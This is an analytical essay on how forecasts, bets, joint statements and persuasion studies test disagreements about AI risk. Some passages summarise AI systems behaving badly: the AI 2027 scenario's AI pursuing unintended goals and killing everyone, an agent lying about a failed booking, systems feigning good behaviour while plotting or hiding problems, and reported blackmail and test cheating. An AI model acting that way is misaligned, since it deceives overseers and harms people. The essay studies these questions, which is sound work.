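By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises how the participants did. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result. The first three rows cover language-model tests of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

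| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the Olympiad result, the experts' forecast had been 2030 and the superforecasters' 2035.

The full set of 38 questions doesn't support taking this as proof that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction are wrong too. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the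 median expert 0.60 million.

Participants did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they beat neither a rule that assumed nothing would change nor one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

The researchers also checked whether people who were more accurate up to 2025 had been more or less worried about long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, including AI. On the evidence so far, neither group can claim that better short-range forecasts make its view of 2100 more credible.

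The AI results weaken the argument that 2100 is too soon for powerful AI, since AI has reached several milestones years before the skeptics who made that argument expected. But most of the 2023 skeptics already thought that powerful AI would arrive this century. Their other reasons for doubt, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of evidence that AI would want to, don't depend on how soon AI reaches milestones like solving Olympiad problems.

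More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

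## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The forecasting studies recruited people to represent each side of the dispute. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, two well-known texts published in April 2025, present conflicting views of AI's future. That November, their writers represented themselves in a joint essay about what they agreed on.

### The two texts

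*AI 2027* is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. By March 2027 it has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working 30 times faster, but other bottlenecks keep progress to only four times faster. The AI then learns to do the rest of the research, and by the end of 2027 OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Along the way the AI develops goals its developers didn't intend. The scenario has two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing against China, the AI kills everyone with a bioweapon. If it slows down, a small committee of executives and officials gains control of a superintelligence that obeys them. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and prizes were planned for the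 best alternative scenarios.

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In slides of the same title about the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Every stage has limits on its speed. For instance, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, with most jobs eventually consisting of directing and supervising AI systems.

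The two sides disagree about whether a company can develop extremely capable AI mostly inside its own laboratory. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, illustrates this with two existing systems. AlphaZero needed three hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken about 20 years to develop, because engineers have to test each version on real roads. If AI research is like chess, automating it could sharply accelerate progress. If it is like driving, developers have to wait until people have used each improvement before they can make the next, and step 2 of the five-step example probably fails.

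Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a laboratory breakthrough would change little until people deployed it. They therefore say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that self-improving AI isn't a crux for them. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, which makes it a crux.

### From a failed search to a joint essay

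The two sides had already argued in public, without much success. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events like elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so humans are unlikely to be near the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because they count tools and training as part of human ability. They declined to answer him in detail and said moderated conversations had worked better for them.

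In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted a two-day workshop. Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, attended, as did Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher. They tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they "were all quite surprised when the effort failed".

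Carlini then drafted a joint essay based on his conversations with both sides. Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

### Five agreements and the disagreement under each

Much of the essay depends on the term "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

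| Both sides accept | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. If strong AGI arrives within ten years, it won't be normal. | It will probably arrive within ten years. | Nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it needs feedback from the real world. |
| AI will probably match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. | Some benchmarks are important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research. | High scores don't mean AI can do the job. People will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
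| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks at the end of 2029. | Developers will probably fix this within ten years. | It will probably take much longer. |
| Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. | Solving it is essential, because other controls will fail on superhuman systems. | Other controls can manage the risk. |
| Rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. | Automated research could cause very rapid improvement. | A lack of real-world data, among other things, could prevent it. |

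The everyday example is booking a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but wouldn't accidentally book a flight to London. The authors think that even in 2029 an AI system might get confused by the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it.

On alignment, both sides want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to limit its power accordingly. In the five-step example, both take step 3 (unintended goals) seriously. They disagree about whether developers could control a misaligned system, which matters for step 5. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

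The two sides disagree about whether an intelligence explosion can happen, but their agreement about secrecy leads both to want companies to disclose their latest capabilities, safety incidents and test results. They also support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

### What the essay lacked as an adversarial collaboration

The project had several parts of an adversarial collaboration. Its authors hold opposing views on questions of fact, searched together for a test, and published jointly with their disagreements stated. However, they didn't agree on a test or write down what each possible result would mean for their views. Carlini organised the work, but he also helped write the essay and had no role in judging a later result. The essay is closer to the joint statement that Kahneman wrote with his former friends than to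 a full adversarial collaboration.

Both sides agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their guide that people may not know when someone has built AGI. The essay gives no equivalent test that *AI 2027* could fail. The *AI 2027* authors think strong AGI will probably arrive within ten years, so a decade without it would be evidence against their view, but not decisive evidence.

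Suppose an undecided reader thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. The *AI 2027* view gives strong AGI by 2035 a 60% chance and the normal-technology view gives it 5%. These figures are invented. If strong AGI arrives, the reader's probability for the *AI 2027* view rises to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) = 92%.

If it doesn't arrive, the probability falls only to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) = 30%.

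Now suppose both views give a 90% chance that AI will saturate most benchmarks by 2028. The reader will stay at 50% whether or not this happens. Likewise, most of the essay's near-term agreements identify events that readers can stop arguing about, but those events can't show which side is right. One reader asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind, and the essay doesn't answer that.

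### Real agreement or vague wording

The workshop's failure to find a near-term dispute is evidence that some of the agreement is real, because the participants publicly disagree and had two days and good reason to find one. *AI 2027* depicts unreliable AI agents in 2025 and says that its most dramatic events begin in 2027. The 2023 forecasting study also found that expectations for 2030 explained little of the disagreement about catastrophe.

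Much of the joint statement's wording would let people with very different forecasts agree to the same sentence. Under a heading that most benchmarks will "likely" saturate soon, the detailed claim is only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gives it a 20% chance and someone who gives it 90% could both accept that claim. None of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029, which might mean they consider it 30% likely or 80% likely.

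The claim about normality is also vague. The essay says that research will accelerate before strong AGI, but "not dramatically so". In *AI 2027*, research speeds up fourfold once AI has automated coding but before it can do everything else, and the essay doesn't say whether that counts as dramatic. The *AI 2027* team weakens the agreement further by adding in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

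"Normal" is also an unusually broad word. A reader in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is the wrong name for that. Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is "almost tautological" to people who share their view of how technology affects society.

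Some of the agreement also depended on timing. All the authors said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but when *AI 2027* came out seven months earlier, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2028, so he couldn't have signed that sentence then. The authors could have distinguished real agreement from loose wording by privately giving a probability for each dated statement and publishing the numbers side by side.

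### The record by October 2026

Benchmark scores have risen at least as fast as the essay suggested. It named ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, as a benchmark that AI might saturate by 2027 or 2028. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported a best score of 0.5% in *ARC-AGI-3* when it released the test in March. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Whether the test is saturated depends on which score counts, and the essay doesn't specify which.

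The doubts about what benchmarks measure have also gained some support. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of a well-known coding test. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. It also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, which would lower them. These flaws make the scores a poor guide to ability, but they don't show that AI is worse at real software work than *AI 2027* assumes.

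The evidence on length of autonomous work is more useful, because *AI 2027* relied on it. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. *AI 2027* noted that this length had doubled every four months since 2024. It said that if the trend kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people years. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that it could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

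A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long as 16 hours, which takes seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach year-long tasks in about July 2028. To reach them by March 2027, task length would have to double about every seven weeks instead of every four months, and *AI 2027* also requires a higher success rate. This doesn't refute the scenario, because the true starting point could be well above 16 hours.

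These measurements don't settle the joint essay's claim that AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods" before strong AGI. The essay doesn't define "long periods", and METR's figure is how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI system can work without supervision.

One joint prediction already looks doubtful. The authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The authors could still argue that mathematics isn't science, or that the model didn't work independently, because their essay doesn't define "science" or "independently".

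The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, graded its own scenario for 2025 and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. The group estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what it had predicted, while leading companies' revenue was 80% of the prediction. The boost to research matters most because the scenario's later events depend on it.

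*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) grades the scenario a second time and estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of its pace. At that rate, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The calculation is crude because the scenario expects progress to accelerate, and if it doesn't, the delay would be much longer. The group also makes its current forecasts conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. This is reasonable, but if companies choose to slow down, a late arrival won't show that those forecasts were wrong.

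Nobody can grade *AI as Normal Technology* in the same way, because its authors refuse to write dated scenarios. Asked about 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They have made a few testable claims, including that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money to charity may not be against someone's interests, but the result makes the prediction look less likely to hold.

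The joint authors ended their essay by saying that they were developing metrics to distinguish the two futures early. They do not appear to have published any by October 2026. Separately, the AI Futures Project ran a survey in January 2026 that invited forecasts of benchmarks, revenues, research speed-ups and public opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor intended to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for important new capabilities.

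### Whether a middle ground exists

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that a middle position is surprisingly hard to find. Each side has a coherent account of how technology changes society, and someone who combines parts of both may contradict themselves. For instance, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2030 and ordinary economic growth until 2050 has to explain why the superintelligence changes so little. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale".

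This is a good reason not to blend two stories into one, but a person can be unsure which story is true. Someone who gives each a 50% chance will make intermediate forecasts without believing an intermediate story. Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the same guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. For example, a reader can take a middle position by expecting slow adoption but thinking powerful AI will be hard to control.

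*AI as Normal Technology* calls its view "as much a prescription as a prediction" because it argues that institutions should keep people in control. If institutions fail to do that and a catastrophe follows, critics could say the prediction was wrong, while defenders could say that nobody had followed the advice. A fair test would have to separate the prediction from the prescription beforehand.

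### The charge that stories of doom are unfalsifiable

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, make a harsher complaint about predictions that AI will kill everyone. They are criticizing Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not *AI 2027*.

Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about today's systems, not for evidence from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. They say that Yudkowsky and Soares instead explain every new observation after the fact, for example by saying that an AI system that behaves well may only be pretending. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They also reject the book's evidence of "alien" motives, such as blackmail and cheating in tests, because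 people do these things too.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behaviour should appear only in very capable systems, so its absence today proves little. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial. Another said that AI wouldn't need alien motives to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish motives would be dangerous too. This commenter wished the critics had strengthened the argument before attacking it. A third objected that strengthening it would replace Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with a different one, which is also Bensinger's objection to steelmanning.

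The commenters are right that an argument can be sound before anyone can test its conclusion. Still, people who say a danger will appear only above some level of capability should describe that level and any warning signs they expect below it. Otherwise no amount of good behaviour by AI systems could count against their claim. The cookie comparison also has a weakness, because people trust colleagues partly from long experience with them, and nobody has such experience with systems far more capable than today's.

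Barnett and colleagues argue instead that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, noticing problems and fixing them. They argue that AI will pass through many intermediate levels of power, much as a company like Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Their view would be wrong if a system learned to hide its problems before developers noticed them, so they too should say what evidence of hiding would change their minds.

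*AI 2027* is only partly open to their complaint. Its forecasts of revenue, research speed and dates can be proved wrong, and its authors have published evidence that progress is behind those forecasts. Its claims about hidden goals are much harder to check. In April 2027 of the scenario, the AI's good behaviour is consistent with successful training and also with a system that is plotting and waiting. But *AI 2027* also predicts that by then the most advanced systems will reason in a form people can't read. If the systems that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, its authors write, people will notice unintended goals much more easily and the story should be more optimistic.

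## What has changed minds about AI risk

Suppose the skeptic talks with the concerned reader for an hour, and by the end of the week he has raised his estimate for step 2, the sharp acceleration, from 45% to 60%. That week, a company also reports that AI has halved the time its research takes, and two forecasters he admires say they have become more worried. He credits the concerned reader's argument, but either the company's report or the forecasters' statements might have changed his estimate without it, or the concerned reader may simply be very good at persuading people.

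These explanations predict different things, so an organiser who plans ahead can tell them apart.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| An argument | He can name the premise he now accepts, and goes back to 45% if it turns out to be false | Give the argument to some people and unrelated reading to others, at random |
| An observed event | People who heard no argument moved at the same time | Record forecasts and promised changes before the event |
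| A change among trusted peers | He moved before he knew the peers' reasons | Tell some people only who changed their mind, and others only the reasons |
| Persuasive skill | A better speaker moves him further with the same case | Have the same speaker argue opposite sides to different listeners |

When someone's trusted peers change their minds about AI risk, that can be good evidence, since the peers may know something that person doesn't. But if two forecasters changed their minds after reading the same essay, they shouldn't be counted as two independent pieces of evidence.

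In the 2023 forecasting study, three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited how governments and the public had responded to AI. This was their own explanation, and nobody tested it.

### A lecture and four short readings

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens everyone's survival. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

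The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The average, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and the other 54 didn't change theirs. People also became somewhat more confident in their answers.

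| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. But the experts' negative average comes from two people, and it could be luck that no expert raised their estimate. Seven of the 32 people who knew a great deal raised theirs. If experts did so at the same rate, a group of ten would include no one who raised their estimate about 8% of the time.

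Newcomers may have shifted more because the arguments persuaded them, while people who had already heard those arguments had presumably taken them into account. Newcomers may also be easier to impress. The study had no comparison group, and attendees answered the second survey straight after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before the talk, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

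In a randomised experiment within Field's survey of AI experts, participants rated nine statements about AI, read a passage that took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. One group read the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI may be hard to align, another a general warning about technology by Bill Joy, a third a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a fourth a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different readings produced similar responses. One expert dismissed a reading as "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

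Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. Some experts saw future AI as a controllable tool, so they thought people could switch it off and that others overstated the risks. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. An argument against one belief may do little to change someone's mind if the other beliefs in the cluster still seem to support that belief.

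Field also suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The experiment does not support this idea, because if it were true, the readings should have made skeptics more worried. But five minutes may be too short to teach anyone an unfamiliar field, and only 87 of the 111 experts reached the questions after the reading.

### Causes and forecasts, more than values

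Arguments about how AI works would not bring the two sides together if they wanted different futures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses long interviews from the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, to look for the source of the disagreement. The paper's 2026 revision covers 493 episodes.

Language models broke each guest's argument into premises of five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in pairs and noted the contradictions between them. A contradiction counted as a root if settling the others would not remove it.

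| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun, an AI researcher, considers the risks manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether other AI systems could contain a failure or there would be no second chance.

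Guests often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer about two-fifths of the value premises and may have missed others. Koçak and colleagues reply that the 2023 forecasting study, whose participants had two months to bring out unstated values, also found little moral conflict. Their method can also detect disputes about values, which made up a third of the contradictions in arguments about AI companions. Still, most of these guests never debated each other, and some of the contradictions might disappear in a conversation. Human reviewers approved nearly all of a sample of the extracted arguments, but that doesn't confirm that the models correctly identified the roots of the disagreements.

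If these results are right, research and events could change minds about AI risk. The podcast analysis can't show whether they have.

### Forecasts that moved after events

The *AI 2027* team's views have moved in both directions. During 2025, Kokotajlo pushed back the date by which he expected strong AGI, but in the group's second grading of the scenario, events were closer to the scenario's pace than in the first. Between the two gradings, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

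Events plausibly caused these revisions, because the scenario's writers could compare its predictions with later measurements. But they graded their own predictions and chose how much weight to give each measurement.

Other forecasters saw the same events and still expect a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in April and May 2026. The median answer gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Some of the gap comes from the demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.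 But someone who doubts that benchmarks measure useful work can reasonably change their forecast very little after a record score.

Forecasts of a single, well-defined event have moved much further. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) reproduces the median forecasts of when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2021 the median was 2043. A year later it was 2029, and it then moved to 2028 and 2026. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. If forecasters could see the median, some may have been following their peers rather than the evidence.

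### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, had made predictions about the same medal. They disagree about whether AI will improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several things he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only shortly before the end of the world.

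Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance at 8% and recorded Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and roughly estimated how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. The last column follows from his 8%, because his forecasts with and without a gold medal, weighted by the chance of each, have to average out to his present one.

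| Christiano's forecast | In 2022 | If AI wins gold | If it doesn't (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| An abrupt jump to very powerful AI | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

Christiano proposed to measure each man's credit in bits, with one bit for each doubling of the ratio between their probabilities for what happened. Yudkowsky would get log₂(16/8) = 1 bit for a gold medal. Otherwise, Christiano would get log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits. A reader who had trusted them equally would then put 67% on Yudkowsky's view after a gold medal and 48% without one. Some commenters thought that doubling the odds on Yudkowsky's view was far too large an update for a question neither man had studied for long. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

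In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that its AI system had scored 35 out of 42 at the Olympiad, exactly the threshold for gold. Both systems solved five of the six problems. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists to grade its answers.

Christiano had settled the terms well before this. A prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. When traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest. According to a later comment on his 2022 post, the market resolved to "yes", "with Paul confirming".

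Neither man appears to have published what he concluded from the result, or whether Christiano changed his other forecasts as he had said he would. The result was also less clear-cut than the score suggests. Mowshowitz points out that Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither system solved. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* adds that the five solved problems were all significantly easier than the hardest one Google's AlphaProof had solved in 2024.

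Christiano warned in 2022 that the bet would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in theorem-proving AI had historically been low. He thought other questions would test this better, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one they disagreed on. After the result, one commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The bet is still the clearest case here of an event that should have changed a mind, because one participant had written down in advance how his view would change.

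### AI systems as persuaders

Neither the Harvard survey nor Field's experiment can show how much the persuader's skill matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, though not on AI risk. It is a revised version of the preprint whose fundraising result appeared in the previous section.

In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

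| Persuader | Average shift compared with neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

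Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. These are correlations, so Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each extra claim persuades or whether a long list just makes a case look strong.

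Most of the effect didn't last. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the day, so nobody knows how much of the audience's change in views remained by the autumn.

The AI also had a larger advantage over human persuaders when listeners knew less about the issue. We therefore can't tell from the larger shift among newcomers at Harvard whether they responded to Soares's argument or to his skill in presenting it. The AI was also tested on policy preferences rather than forecasts, and with paid survey participants, who may be much easier to persuade than someone who has studied AI risk for years.

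### What a changed mind is evidence of

An observer who sees the skeptic change his mind would like to conclude that the concerned reader's argument is sound. That depends on how often an unsound argument would have changed his mind too. Suppose the observer starts by thinking that the argument is as likely to be sound as not. From an awkward speaker, a sound argument persuades the skeptic 40% of the time and an unsound one 10%. If he changes his mind, the probability that the argument is sound rises to

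0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 80%.

From a very persuasive speaker, the figures are 60% and 45%. All of these are invented. The same change of mind now raises the probability only to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.45) = 57%.

Skilled speakers persuade more people, but their successes are weaker evidence about the quality of their arguments. A failure to persuade can also be uninformative. Field's experts, for example, may have been unmoved because the passages were weak or short, or because the experts had good answers to them.

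An organiser can learn more from a change of mind by giving both sides equally skilled speakers, or by having the skeptic read the arguments in plain writing at his own pace. The skeptic should then name the premise he now accepts, and someone who rejects the conclusion should check whether that premise is true. Asking the skeptic again after six months would remove some of the effect of a good performance, though he may also have forgotten good arguments by then.

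### Other things to measure

If organisers judge a debate about AI risk by how many minds it changes, they have a reason to use the most persuasive debater available, which may now be an AI. They would also count a change towards a false belief as a success.

An exchange can instead be judged by whether it makes the disagreement clearer. Koçak and colleagues argue that a map of a dispute helps the public and policymakers even if the opponents never converge. The joint essay did this when it identified the disagreement over whether a company can develop strong AGI inside a laboratory. An organiser could measure clarity by asking outsiders, before and after they read the exchange, to predict how each side will answer new questions. If their predictions improve, they have learned something from the exchange. But outsiders may understand why two people disagree and still not know who is right.

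Better forecasts would show that, eventually. The difficulty is how slowly the evidence builds up. In the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky would have gained a full bit if AI won gold but lost 0.13 bits if it didn't. Even if his 16% was exactly right, his expected gain was only

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05 bits.

He would need about 20 independent bets like it to expect one bit of credit. Christiano wrote that a "bigger portfolio of bets" would have been better. People who disagree about AI risk could record dozens of forecasts that will resolve within a year or two, though they would still have to decide how much accuracy on those questions should count when judging predictions of a catastrophe decades away.

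The quickest check for a scenario's author is whether the scenario has improved. The concerned reader added a slow route to catastrophe because of her pre-mortem, and she learned from writing her steelman that she needs to find out how well small training runs predict large ones. Both improvements are useful even if neither she nor the skeptic changes their mind about the overall risk. But a revision that only protects the conclusion from an objection can make the scenario worse. One way to tell is to check whether the new draft makes more predictions that could turn out to be wrong, and whether they would do so sooner than those in the old draft.
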